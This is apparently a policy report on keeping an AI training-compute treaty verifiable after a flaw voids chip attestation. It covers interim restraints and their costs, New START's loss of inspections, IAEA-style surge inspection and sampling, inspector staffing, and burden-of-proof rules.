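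Replacing the chips themselves would take longer. If makers could supply 200,000 chips a month, replacing the two states' 4 million would take 20 months. Even a state that had replaced 90 per cent of its chips would still have 200,000 old ones, far more than the 260 that would make a flaw serious. The parties should therefore replace chips one whole site at a time. With 90 per cent replaced, the old chips would be at 20 sites in each state instead of spread over 200, and inspectors could concentrate on those 20.

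DigiCert's staff couldn't judge special cases during the emergency, so an AI treaty should list in advance any systems whose repairs may be postponed, such as those used by emergency services. If a state's exempt systems total 260 H100-equivalents or more, they would need another form of monitoring from the first day.

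## Keeping limits in place while verification is impaired

If the two states in the example agreement need 20 months to replace their chips, they need rules for that period. The limit of 10^24 operations stays legally binding, but attestation can no longer show whether either state is complying. The states can rely on their remaining checks, or they can add interim restraint, meaning temporary limits on activity while verification is impaired. Interim restraint can be as mild as stopping large training runs for a few weeks or as harsh as switching off every affected chip.

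### Why the limit should outlast the failed layer

A flaw in attestation removes evidence about training runs but does not make the runs safer, so the reasons for limiting them remain. Lifting the limit would also be hard to undo, because a state could train a powerful model during a one-month lapse and keep copies of it after engineers had repaired the chips.

The main argument for letting the limit lapse is that an honest state may be the only one obeying it. Suppose a state would lose 100 units by obeying while its rival cheats, and 40 if the limit lapsed and both raced. Obeying is better if the chance that the rival cheats is below 40 per cent. If the rival has a 5 per cent chance of starting to cheat in any given month, the cumulative chance passes 40 per cent after ten months, when the states have replaced only half their chips. Interim restraint that cut the monthly chance to 2.5 per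 cent would keep the cumulative chance just under 40 per cent for the full 20 months of the replacement. These figures are invented, but a bare promise will generally work better during a short repair than a long one.

### How soon restraint must begin

The breakout time of 56 hours assumes that chips run at half their peak rate, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic. At 40 per cent, the 10,000 H100-equivalents at an average site perform about 4 × 10^18 operations a second (10,000 × 990 trillion × 0.4) and reach 10^24 operations in about 2.9 days. A site with 1,000 needs 29 days, and one with 100,000 needs seven hours. Chips can also work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, which would cut the average site's time to about 35 hours.

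Most of these times are far shorter than the weeks the technical commission may need, so some restraint has to begin with the first notice.

The limit leaves a margin for error. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 partly because they expect models trained at that scale with current algorithms not to be dangerous. An average site would need 29 days to reach ten times the limit, so restraint that begins within two or three days might stop an illegal run while it is still fairly harmless. A site with 100,000 chips would reach ten times the limit in 2.9 days, which is a reason to begin with the largest sites.

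### Options from lightest to heaviest

The cost of each option depends mainly on how many chips it leaves idle, and rental prices give a rough value for the lost work. Baker and colleagues assume that an H100 rents for $2 an hour, based on sources from 2023 and 2024. At that price, switching off 2 million H100s would cost a state $96 million a day. Prices may have changed considerably since 2024, and each 50-cent change in the hourly rate changes the total by $24 million a day.

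| Measure | Rough daily cost to each state | Time an average site needs to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Limit continues unverified | None | 2.9 days |
| Freeze on new large runs | Up to $10 million, if a tenth of the chips do such training | 2.9 days, if the operator ignores the freeze |
| Slower connections between chips | Depends on which services need fast ones | Much longer with the training methods of 2025 |
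| Half the sites shut down | $48 million | 2.9 days at the sites still running |
| Chips held to a tenth of their speed | $86 million | 29 days |
| All chips shut down | $96 million | Impossible on declared chips |

A freeze could cover every new training run above 10^22 operations, the level at which the MIRI draft begins to require approval. Developers would lose little, since they can save a half-trained model and resume later. A cheat could ignore the freeze as easily as the original limit, but the freeze would be easier to verify with the remaining methods, because inspectors would only have to determine whether a site is doing any substantial training rather than measure the size of a run. Power readings may help with that, although Baker and colleagues warn that the distinction between training and running a model is becoming less useful. Developers increasingly run finished models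 to produce training data for new ones.

Slower connections between chips would make cheating physically harder. Article VII(4) of the MIRI draft lets the technical body restrict the bandwidth between chips, the chips' speed or the numerical precision of their calculations. With 2025 algorithms, training needs much more bandwidth than running a finished model, so a data centre with slow connections could keep running a chatbot but would struggle to train its successor. Baker and colleagues mention a related idea, locking chips into small fixed sets that are impractical for training.

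The parties should impose such a cap with cables that an inspector can see, because an operator who could forge attestations might also be able to lift a cap enforced by the chip's own software. Researchers could also weaken the cap by finding better ways to train over slow connections. The MIRI draft restricts research on training methods that would work outside monitored facilities, but the example agreement has no such rule.

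Reducing chip speed is a poor option because it slows permitted work as much as forbidden work. An operator could get the same 29-day breakout time by switching off nine chips in ten and running the rest normally. This would reduce permitted work by the same amount, and inspectors can check an unplugged server more easily than a speed setting.

Closing half the sites reduces the number of places inspectors have to watch, so it makes sense when there are too few inspectors for all 400 sites. It does not slow the sites that stay open. The parties would also have to move essential services to those sites, which might not have room for them.

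### Switching the chips off

Article VII(3) of the MIRI draft requires operators to power off hardware that current methods can't adequately verify, which skips directly to the last row of the table. Scher and colleagues expect current chips to have weaknesses that would let owners bypass remote monitoring, so they think verification will require either continuous on-site monitoring or a shutdown until the technology matures. If only attestation fails, the rule need not apply where inspectors are already on site and can see enough to verify the hardware adequately.

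That exception would help military and intelligence data centres less than other sites, because Article VII(5) allows sensitive facilities to use more automated monitoring and admit fewer foreign inspectors. These data centres would therefore depend most on the equipment that had just failed, and would be among the first that the rule required to close. Governments would probably resist closing them more than any others.

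How reasonable the rule seems depends on how much harm you think one secret project could do. Scher and colleagues compare the creation of a single superintelligence to a mass thermonuclear exchange, and someone who shares that view will think $96 million a day is cheap. A government that mainly fears losing a commercial or military lead will find that cost harder to justify.

Baker and colleagues treat a shutdown as an emergency measure. When evidence is ambiguous, they describe responses that escalate from requests for clarification to a focused investigation and more intrusive checks. In extreme cases, one side could demand a precautionary pause, in which the other switches off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation, though they warn of the "high economic cost" of doing so.

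This pause is meant for cases where one state is suspected of cheating, so it would need changes for cases where a verification method fails through no one's fault. Both states should pause on the same terms, and complying should not count as an admission of guilt. Even with these changes, the pause would give assurance only about declared clusters. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably find hidden data centres of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are unsure about those with 1,000. A hidden site with 1,000 could reach the limit in 29 days, even if every declared chip were off.

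Shutting down the chips for the 22 days that the commission might need to grade the flaw would cost each state about $2.1 billion. Keeping them all off for the 20 months it would take to replace them would cost about $58 billion, nearly as much as buying 2 million new ones at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give. Restarting each site as its new chips arrived would roughly halve that cost. A government facing such costs might decide that leaving the treaty would be cheaper.

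Rental prices also leave out the harm to people who depend on the chips. A hospital that uses AI to read scans may not have enough radiologists to take over on short notice. The Dutch government kept some compromised DigiNotar certificates in use for weeks because its own services relied on them. AI chips would probably support many more services than those certificates did.

With an automatic shutdown, a state that depended less on AI than its rival could also damage the rival's economy by falsely reporting a flaw, or threaten to do so in an unrelated dispute. Honest states would have a reason to keep quiet, since reporting a genuine flaw would close their own data centres. A freeze on training would give an accuser much less leverage.

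The freeze should begin automatically with the first notice, but more burdensome measures should wait for a successful demonstration. After that, operators would install slow connections at the affected sites, beginning with the largest. A site would have to shut down only if its operator refused access or if neither inspectors nor any other method could check it.

### New START without inspections

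New START provides the best real evidence on whether rivals keep limits they can't fully check. The treaty took effect in February 2011 and allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could make 18 inspections a year. They also exchanged data twice a year, notified each other when weapons moved, and watched each other by satellite. By February 2023 they had carried out 328 inspections and sent more than 25,000 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty*.

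The United States and Russia agreed to stop New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. They kept exchanging data and notifications, so they had lost one verification method, and neither was to blame. In early 2021 they extended the treaty to February 2026, the longest extension it permitted. *Russia Suspends New START* (Bugos, 2023) reports that they discussed restarting inspections from the middle of that year but could not agree on how. The treaty's commission last met in October 2021.

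Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the United States broke off a wider dialogue on nuclear stability. When Washington tried to resume inspections that August, Russia exempted all its facilities from them. The Russian foreign ministry complained that the Americans had tried to inspect while issues remained unresolved, on terms that gave them "unilateral advantages", according to the Arms Control Association. The ministry argued that Western visa and travel restrictions kept Russian inspectors from reaching American bases. The association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections* records the State Department's reply that sanctions did not stop the inspectors. American officials later said that the inspectors had visas, their aircraft had usable routes, and they could also take commercial flights.

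They also disagreed about a clause in the treaty's protocol that allowed temporary exemptions from inspection. Russia invoked it for the whole country. The United States held that it covered only specific conditions at specific facilities, and that Russia had not named any.

The commission was due to discuss all this in Cairo in late November 2022, but Russia called off the meeting shortly before it began. According to the Arms Control Association, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov called this a postponement and gave technical and political reasons, including the war. The protocol required a meeting within 45 days of the requested date, and Russia let the deadline pass. In a January 2023 report, the United States formally found that Russia had broken the treaty by refusing inspections and failing to hold the meeting. In the same report, it judged that Russia was probably still within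 the warhead limit at the end of 2022.

President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START on 21 February 2023, although the treaty had no provision for suspension. Russia promised to keep observing the treaty's numerical limits. *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos, 2023) describes Russia's grievances. Russia said it could not confirm that the United States had properly converted 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 B-52 bombers to non-nuclear use. It called American requests to inspect its bases cynical because Ukraine had tried to strike those bases, with American help according to Moscow. Putin also wanted the United States to end its support for Ukraine, and he wanted arms talks to include the British and French arsenals. The United States rejected each complaint, said it had shown Russia the converted weapons, and considered the suspension legally invalid.

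The United States withheld its data as a countermeasure but voluntarily published its total numbers in May. That let it show restraint without resuming the full exchange. A state in the example agreement could do the same with its training records.

The limits seem to have held fairly well. Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, listed 1,549 warheads, one below the maximum. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expressed high confidence that Russia did not engage in large-scale activity above the limits in 2024. But Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year, and the department could not certify compliance. Without new declarations, the United States had no treaty baseline to compare its intelligence with, and it could no longer choose a missile at a base and count its warheads. The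 department thought that inspections and data would have reduced the uncertainty without removing it. When it raised its concerns, Russia repeated its promise to observe the limits in December 2024 but declined to discuss the concerns.

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year after the treaty expired. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the offer included no verification. President Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but the United States had given no formal answer when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) says the two sides reportedly discussed a six-month informal understanding. American officials didn't confirm this, and wanted a new treaty that also covered China's growing arsenal and all of Russia's nuclear weapons, including the shorter-range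 ones that New START left out. Russian foreign minister Sergei Lavrov said on 11 February that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

The two governments have not agreed on a replacement. Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026) reported Ryabkov saying in July that Washington had declined to observe the limits voluntarily and had chosen an arms race. In October, he saw no basis for resuming arms control talks with the United States, according to RIA Novosti's *Рябков* (2026). Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out that China has little reason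 to accept limits while it has just over 600 warheads and the other two have more than 5,000 each. In December, Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reported that there were still no negotiations and called for a freeze on the size of nuclear forces.

New START's limits lasted nearly six years without inspections, the last three of them also without Russian data. That is encouraging for an AI treaty, but nuclear weapons are easier to limit while verification is impaired. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load weapons onto bombers within days or weeks. Adding warheads across the submarine fleet would take many months, because each submarine has to return to port. Satellites and other intelligence let the United States rule out a large breach, whereas an illegal training run might look much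 like ordinary work from outside. The State Department also did not consider Russia's violations a threat to national security. A few extra warheads matter little when each side has over a thousand, but one forbidden AI model could matter much more.

### Which clause might have helped

New START would probably have benefited most from a clause on how to restart inspections. The two governments could agree to pause inspections without agreeing on how to resume them, so they had to bargain over visas, flight routes and health rules. A good restart clause would have set a date for ending the pause and required each side to admit one inspection team in the same week. If a team could not travel, the host would have had to provide transport or postpone its own inspection abroad. Russia could then have tested its complaint about unequal access, and the United States would have learned sooner whether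 travel was the real obstacle.

Talks on resuming inspections began about seven months before the invasion of Ukraine, and a restart clause might have worked in that period. It probably would not have prevented the 2023 suspension. Putin's conditions were mostly about the war, and Bugos quotes the arms control analyst Andrey Baklitskiy calling the suspension "a political decision". But if inspections had already resumed, Russia would have had to stop them openly, and could not have presented its refusal as continuing a pandemic measure.

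A tighter exemption clause would also have helped, for example one that required a reason for each facility, capped the length of an exemption and limited how many facilities a state could exempt at once. The 45-day rule for commission meetings was already clear, but nothing happened automatically when Russia ignored it. In an AI treaty, the interim measures should stay in force until the commission meets, so that a state can't escape them by staying away.

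Russia's offer to prolong New START's limits required an American answer, and the United States never formally gave one. If the treaty had kept its limits in force for a year after expiry unless a party objected in writing, the limits would have continued even without an American answer. The example agreement should extend its limits this way whenever it would otherwise expire during a repair. It should also end the interim measures one site at a time, as inspectors confirm that new chips or substitute checks are working, and reopen equal capacity in both states on the same day. Otherwise the state that finished its repairs first could resume training while its rival was still frozen, and the slower state might refuse to extend the freeze.

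## Using more on-site inspection in place of the failed layer

A freeze on training or a set of slow cables restrains a rival only if someone can check that it is in place. Without attestation, people have to do most of that checking. An AI treaty could therefore provide for surge inspection, a temporary, pre-agreed increase in on-site inspection. Inspectors can start without new technology, and a flaw in a chip doesn't change what they see. Unlike attestation, though, looking at a rack of servers can't reveal what the chips are computing.

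### What inspectors can and cannot check

An inspector can count chips, compare serial numbers with the baseline declaration, look for broken seals, trace cables and confirm that an idle server is unplugged. These checks need a good list to compare against. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) suggests adapting the itemised lists of nuclear material that facilities send to the IAEA. Data centres would confidentially declare their networking equipment, memory and cooling as well as their chips. Krawec rates the idea's feasibility as low for now because no authority can demand such lists, but a treaty could create that authority.

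Inspectors can also interview staff, because exploiting a flaw takes accomplices. Baker and colleagues list the people likely to know about a secret run at a declared site, including the engineers who carried it out, the officials who ordered it and the staff who manage the cluster. Forging attestations would probably also take hardware security experts. One academic whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 of them, including graduate students. Inspectors could protect anyone who talks by interviewing every employee for the same length of time.

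A running chip looks much the same whether it is training a model or answering questions, so inspectors need another way to tell which it is doing. They could pick a chip at random, have the operator hand over a copy of its current job, and repeat part of the work on a small cluster that both states guard. The operator would have to explain any mismatch. Results can also differ when the operator is honest, for example because of random numbers or the order in which a chip adds numbers. Baker and colleagues identify six such causes for finished models and a fairly simple fix for each, but operators would have to apply the fixes before the crisis. Operators would also have to store usage data for the repeats. The same paper estimates that this would add roughly 0.01 per cent to the cost of running a model.

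If the parties have no such cluster, they can choose temporary rules that are easier to check. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors can verify a cap on the number of chips a state owns without knowing what the chips do. The same is true of a rule requiring slow cables, so surge inspection works best alongside physical restraints.

### What the IAEA does when seals or cameras fail

The 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary explains how inspectors grade results from seals and cameras. A result is acceptable if the device worked as specified, its data support the operator's declarations and nothing suggests tampering. A broken seal, or even an interruption in the lighting, can make the result "not acceptable", and inspectors then take predefined follow-up steps. Ordinary work that the operator announced in advance can make a result "inconclusive". The agency doesn't assume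 that an anomaly means someone has removed material.

A backup device can often resolve the doubt left by a failed one. The glossary distinguishes a duplicate, which is a second device similar to the first, from a "dual" system, in which two independent devices cover each plausible route for removing material and have no common weakness. A seal and a camera could form a dual system. The agency normally uses dual systems where material is hard to measure, because inspectors are less likely to need to measure it again if one device still works. In the example agreement, a second attestation chip of the same design would only be a duplicate, and the flaw would disable both.

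If the seals and cameras are inconclusive, inspectors measure the material again. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary calls this the "ultimate resolution" of such anomalies. Inspectors can also isolate unverified material until they have time to measure it. Baker and colleagues quote the agency's description of re-establishing an inventory as "time consuming and costly".

The 2022 glossary also has a rule for broken equipment that an AI treaty could copy almost word for word. If a component critical to a device's security is compromised, the agency cannot authenticate the device's data or use them to draw conclusions, even without evidence that a state exploited the weakness.

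Remeasuring would achieve less under an AI treaty than under a nuclear one. Inspectors can still weigh plutonium that has been in a container since last year. A forbidden training run uses up no chips, so a recount can show that all the declared hardware is present but not what it was used for.

### How many sites to visit

The IAEA uses a simple formula to decide how many items to check. Applied to data centres, *N* is the number of sites, *d* is the number in violation, and *β* is the accepted chance of missing them all. The number of sites to visit, rounded up, is

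*n* = *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*d*))

If inspectors visit a random share *n*/*N* of the sites, the chance of missing any given violating site is 1 − *n*/*N*, and the chance of missing all *d* violating sites is about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. Setting this second probability equal to *β* and solving for *n* gives the formula. The table uses *β* = 0.05, a 5 per cent chance of missing every violation.

| Sites in violation | Visits needed among 200 sites | Visits needed among 100 sites |
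|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 95 |
| 2 | 156 | 78 |
| 5 | 91 | 46 |
| 10 | 52 | 26 |
| 20 | 28 | 14 |

The result depends heavily on *d*. The IAEA calculates it by dividing the amount of material a state would want to divert by the average amount in each item. If a state would have to take a little from many containers, *d* is large and a modest sample is enough. In the example agreement, one average data centre is enough to reach the training limit, so *d* is 1 and inspectors must visit 190 of the 200 sites in each state. At New START's rate of 18 inspections a year, that would take more than ten years.

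The formula gives a smaller sample for missing chips because a cheat needs many of them. To reach the limit in 90 days at a hidden site, a state would have to remove about 260 chips. With *N* at 2 million and *d* at 260, inspectors would have to check about 23,000 chips, or 115 at each site. They would pick serial numbers at random from the declaration and confirm that each chip was in place, which might take two people a day per site. The sample works equally well whether the missing chips came from one site or from all 200.

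The IAEA's basic formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every violation they encounter. If they noticed only half of the forbidden runs at the sites they visit, they would need about 104 visits instead of 52 to find at least one of ten violating sites. If only one site were in violation, they would have a 50 per cent chance of missing it even after visiting all 200.

### Why visits miss a short run

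A visit also has to happen at the right time. If inspectors arrive at each site once a month, on a random day and without warning, the chance that they interrupt a 56-hour run is about 8 per cent. With notice, the chance is close to zero. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives a state 24 hours to admit a challenge inspection, during which officials from another party may search people and vehicles leaving the site. These searches could catch someone removing chips, but an operator could save the half-trained model, run a chatbot during the visit and resume the training afterwards.

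Inspectors already inside can do much better with random spot checks. At an average site, a forbidden run takes about 560,000 chip-hours, whether the operator uses all 10,000 chips for 56 hours or 260 chips for 90 days. Suppose inspectors check a randomly chosen chip at random moments, *r* times an hour on average. The chance that they miss the run is about e^(−56*r*) in both cases, so the operator gains nothing by using fewer chips for longer. Spreading the run over several sites doesn't help either if inspectors check every site at the same rate.

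To reduce the chance of a miss to 5 per cent, inspectors need about 1.3 checks a day at each site, or 257 a day in each state. If the chips use 8-bit numbers and finish the job in 35 hours, inspectors need about two checks a day at each site. These numbers are manageable, but the checks must come at all hours and leave the operator no time to swap the job. The checks also depend on the guarded cluster, because without it inspectors would learn very little about the chips they chose.

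Seals are the main alternative to keeping inspectors on site constantly. If a mixed team installs slow cables and seals the connectors, an intact seal a month later is good evidence that nobody has changed the wiring. One visit can then cover the whole month, but it rules out training only to the extent that slow cables prevent it.

### How many inspectors

Suppose two inspectors are on duty at each site at all times, so that one can watch the equipment while the other carries out a check. That comes to 336 hours of work a week. After leave and training, a full-time inspector averages about 34 hours a week over the year, so each site needs ten people. Two existing arrangements give a lower and a higher figure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, Scher and colleagues note. At the other extreme, 30 American inspectors lived beside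 the missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*

| Staffing | 200 sites | 100 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Two residents per site, not around the clock | 400 | 200 |
| Two on duty at all hours | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Thirty per site, as at Votkinsk | 6,000 | 3,000 |

These figures are for one state's data centres, so the example agreement would need twice as many people in total. No existing inspectorate is close to that size. The IAEA had about 275 inspectors whom it regularly sent into the field in 2021, according to one of its publications. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, has about 100, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Together, the two agencies would have slightly fewer inspectors than the smallest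 number in the first column.

The IAEA can cover its sites because its inspectors rarely stay at them. They spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, according to NEI Magazine, which is equivalent to about 38 people working there all year. Keeping two inspectors at each of 200 data centres around the clock would require 400 on duty at all times. The agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). That is a little over two for each of the more than 1,300 facilities and other locations the IAEA reported for 2024. The agency can also keep people in place when necessary, as it has done at Ukraine's nuclear power plants by rotating teams. Its director general, Grossi, reported in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*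 (2025) that difficult conditions had delayed one rotation.

Recruiting inspectors would be harder than paying for them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put salaries for IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000. At the top of that range, 2,000 inspectors would cost $260 million a year. The shutdown they might make unnecessary would cost more than that in three days, at $96 million a day. Senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million, so an inspectorate would struggle to hire them at ordinary pay. Paying every inspector $500,000 would cost $1 billion a year, or about as much as ten days of a shutdown. Most inspectors would not need a senior engineer's skills, though, because technicians can count chips and check cables.

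Closing half the sites would halve the number of inspectors needed, but the parties would probably still have to add inspectors gradually until every remaining site was covered. A state with 200 trained inspectors ready could cover 20 sites at first and should start with the largest.

### Investigating when nobody is a suspect

Baker and colleagues describe two ways to intensify verification after ambiguous findings. In a focused investigation, the verifier concentrates on the organisations, sites or employees in doubt. It might sample more of their chips and computing jobs, interview more staff, or assign more analysts and satellites. If doubts remain, the two sides can agree to more intrusive verification. A compliance test that normally gives only a yes or no could release more information, and more people could examine the declared work directly. The suspected party's own employees would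 examine it first, and the other side's inspectors might eventually read its code.

These steps were designed for doubts about one party, so they would work differently after a no-fault failure. If every chip has the flaw, there is no reason to focus on any particular site. The parties would have to choose sites by size and by a random draw to which both states contribute. Baker and colleagues also expect the burden of a focused investigation to encourage the inspected party to be careful. That incentive makes little sense when the operator did nothing to cause the flaw, so the treaty should compensate operators for the disruption.

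More intrusive checks are also harder to justify when no particular operator is under suspicion. A few kilobytes of extra test output might expose a company's algorithms, and the exposure would be permanent even if the chips were repaired within a month. It would be sensible to increase sampling at every site first, and to release more information only where a spot check produced a mismatch. The mismatch would raise doubts about a particular operator, so the procedure would apply again.

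### Whether the inspectors' tools share the flaw

Inspectors depend on electronics too. The IAEA's active seals contain a battery-powered circuit that logs each opening and protects the log with cryptography. If such a seal used the same signature method as the AI chips, the flaw might let someone forge the seal's log as well. A shared component is a realistic worry because the Infineon flaw affected far more than Estonia's identity cards.

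Passive seals avoid this problem because they contain no circuits. Each has a number and unique markings, and inspectors check it for damage or substitution. They are less convenient because each works only once and inspectors may have to send some types to headquarters for checking. The parties should keep enough in stock to seal every site. Printed serial lists and simple current meters would be useful for the same reason. Inspectors can use the meters to confirm that a server is drawing no current and therefore isn't training anything.

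The guarded cluster might contain the same faulty chips. If the attack requires physical access, joint guards can prevent it. If a stolen key allows someone to approve false software updates, the cluster must stay offline and run software that both states checked before the theft. Chips from another maker would be safer still. The IAEA assesses equipment for vulnerabilities before authorising it, sometimes with outside experts. An AI treaty's technical commission could go further and record the chips, keys and software libraries in every inspection tool, so that it could identify the affected tools within hours of a flaw report.

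### Drafting the surge clause

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and found that two-party treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time. The example agreement would probably do the same. For a wider AI treaty, they recommend continuous electronic monitoring as the main layer and on-site inspection as the backstop. If the monitoring has a systemic flaw, on-site inspection has to provide most of the verification, and an inspectorate built for occasional visits would be far too small.

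Each state should therefore maintain a reserve of trained inspectors who have other jobs and take part in yearly exercises at the other state's data centres. The MIRI draft requires both the inspected and the requesting party to approve the members of a challenge inspection team. In a surge, that would let a state delay inspections by rejecting proposed inspectors. The parties should approve the reserve in advance, and any later objection to an inspector should take effect only once the objecting state has accepted a replacement.

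Access terms also have to be agreed in advance. The dispute over visas and flights under New START is a good argument for issuing long-term visas and fixing landing rights when the treaty takes effect. The MIRI draft suggests inspectors should be able to reach any declared cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. Even with clear terms, a state can still refuse access. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, and ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) reported in June that the IAEA had been unable to inspect Iranian facilities affected by the war a year earlier. A site that refuses access should therefore have to shut down.

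An annual quota would quickly halt a surge in inspections. The MIRI draft allows 20 challenge inspections a year in each party's territory. That limit doesn't apply to its continuous verification at declared clusters, but a treaty that relied mainly on chips for verification might have no other inspections. If one of 200 sites were violating the treaty, 20 random visits would have a 10 per cent chance of including it. Challenge inspections also require credible information about dangerous activity, and a shared flaw provides none about any particular site. Surge inspections should therefore be a separate category with no annual limit, and should begin automatically when the commission confirms the flaw. The challenge quota should remain available for suspected hidden data centres, which inspectors stationed at declared sites would not see.

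Governments will worry about letting hundreds of foreigners into their data centres. The MIRI draft forbids inspectors from removing storage devices or data from monitored training sites, and a surge clause could also require escorts and agreed routes. To check declarations, Baker and colleagues suggest that an employee read them on a guarded computer, with representatives of both sides in the room but unable to see the screen. The verifier receives only a cryptographic fingerprint, which it can compare with the version declared elsewhere. At military sites, a mixed team might make one supervised visit to install slow cables and passive seals, then return only to examine them.

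The terms should be the same for both states, but equal numbers of inspectors would be unfair if one had many more data centres. The treaty could instead require, for example, that inspectors cover the same percentage of each state's computing capacity by the end of each week. If one state fell behind in admitting inspectors, the other could slow its own admissions to match, but could not send home inspectors already in place.

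The parties should fund the inspection surge before they need it. The United States and China provide 45 per cent of the IAEA's budget and increasingly pay late, according to nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). In June the agency's head warned that the IAEA might not be able to meet its legal obligations without significant payments soon. In the example agreement, each state could pay its own inspectors and deposit half the cost of seals, the guarded cluster and compensation in a joint fund when the treaty takes effect. Splitting these costs equally would avoid an argument over whose company designed the faulty chip.

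The clause also needs a condition for ending the surge, or governments will fear that the inspectors will never leave. A fixed date would be risky because a state could delay its repairs until the inspectors had to go home. The surge should instead end site by site, like the interim restraints, perhaps 30 days after a site's new chips pass inspection. A site still waiting for new chips after 24 months, four months longer than the expected replacement period, should have to shut down.

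## Judging past compliance when the old evidence is void

Inspectors can establish what a data centre is doing now, but they can't directly check what it was doing last year, and the example agreement's attestations for the past 14 months are void. A government that thinks its rival trained a forbidden model in that time will be reluctant to keep observing the limit. The parties therefore need a way to judge compliance during that period, and a rule about who has to prove what.

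### What the remaining evidence is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change a probability. Suppose that, before seeing any monitoring data, a state puts the chance that its rival broke the limit at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. Attestation and the power sensors then both show nothing wrong. Assume that an honest rival would always produce clean results, while a cheat would get past attestation 5 per cent of the time and past the sensors 30 per cent of the time. If the two layers are independent, each clean result multiplies the odds of cheating by that layer's miss rate:

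1/9 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 1/600

When attestation counts as evidence, the probability that the rival cheated is about 0.2 per cent. With attestation void, only the sensors count, and the odds are 1/9 × 0.30 = 1/30, a probability of about 3 per cent. Cheating now looks nearly 20 times as likely as before, although the state has learned nothing new about what its rival did.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. A more suspicious government that started at 50 per cent would revise its estimate from 1.5 per cent to 23 per cent. Two governments could therefore agree completely about the equipment and still disagree about whether the treaty is worth keeping.

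Multiplying the miss rates is correct only if the layers fail for unrelated reasons. An operator might disguise a training run so well that both the software record and the power use look normal. If the sensors miss 80 per cent of the cheating that attestation misses, the original probability that the state cheated should have been 0.4 per cent instead of 0.2. Losing attestation still raises that probability to 3 per cent, because the sensors' overall miss rate hasn't changed. A shared component would do more damage. If the sensors sign their readings with the chips' compromised keys, both layers are void and the probability returns to 10 per cent. If there is a one-in-five chance that they do, it is about 5 per cent.

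The calculation also depends on whether the rival knew of the flaw. A rival that didn't know could not have exploited the flaw, so its clean attestations are as reliable as before. A rival that did know had more reason to cheat and more time to work out how to fool the sensors too. Suppose such a rival would cheat 40 per cent of the time and get past the sensors 60 per cent of the time, with the other figures unchanged.

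| Initial estimate that the rival knew of the flaw | Chance that it cheated, given clean results |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 3% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 100% | 29% |

These inputs are all invented, but they suggest that investigators should spend much of their time finding out who knew about the flaw and when, starting with the chip makers' logs of flaw reports.

### Four rules for the burden of proof

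The treaty could presume compliance and treat the 14 months as verified. This is quick, suits a failure that was nobody's fault, and lets the parties concentrate on repairs. But it would reward a state that had found the flaw early and used it, and give operators little reason to keep good records. The suspicious government at 23 per cent would probably not accept it.

A second possibility is to leave compliance during that period undecided and require any accuser to show a breach. This protects honest states from having to prove they committed no breach, and makes it harder to use the flaw as an excuse for leaving the treaty. But the evidence is inside the accused state's buildings. The International Court of Justice dealt with this problem in *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949).

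In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 people died. The judges could not establish who had laid the mines. Britain blamed two Yugoslav ships, and a former Yugoslav officer testified that he had seen mines loaded onto them, but the judges wanted more certainty for such a serious charge. They also held that Albania's control of the waters neither proved that it knew of the mines nor shifted the burden of proof.

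Control still had some legal effect. Britain could ask Albania for an explanation, and Albania could not simply answer that it knew nothing. Britain could also rely more freely on indirect evidence, because a victim can rarely collect direct proof on another state's territory. The inferences from that evidence had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

The indirect evidence was strong. Albania watched the channel closely and had fired towards British cruisers that May. When Britain swept the mines in November, Albania protested about the British ships but not about the minefield. The court's experts calculated that the minelayers had worked close to the shore for at least two hours. They then sent a blacked-out boat past the coast on a moonless night, and observers at one of the lookout points saw and heard it. The judges concluded that Albania must have known about the minelaying.

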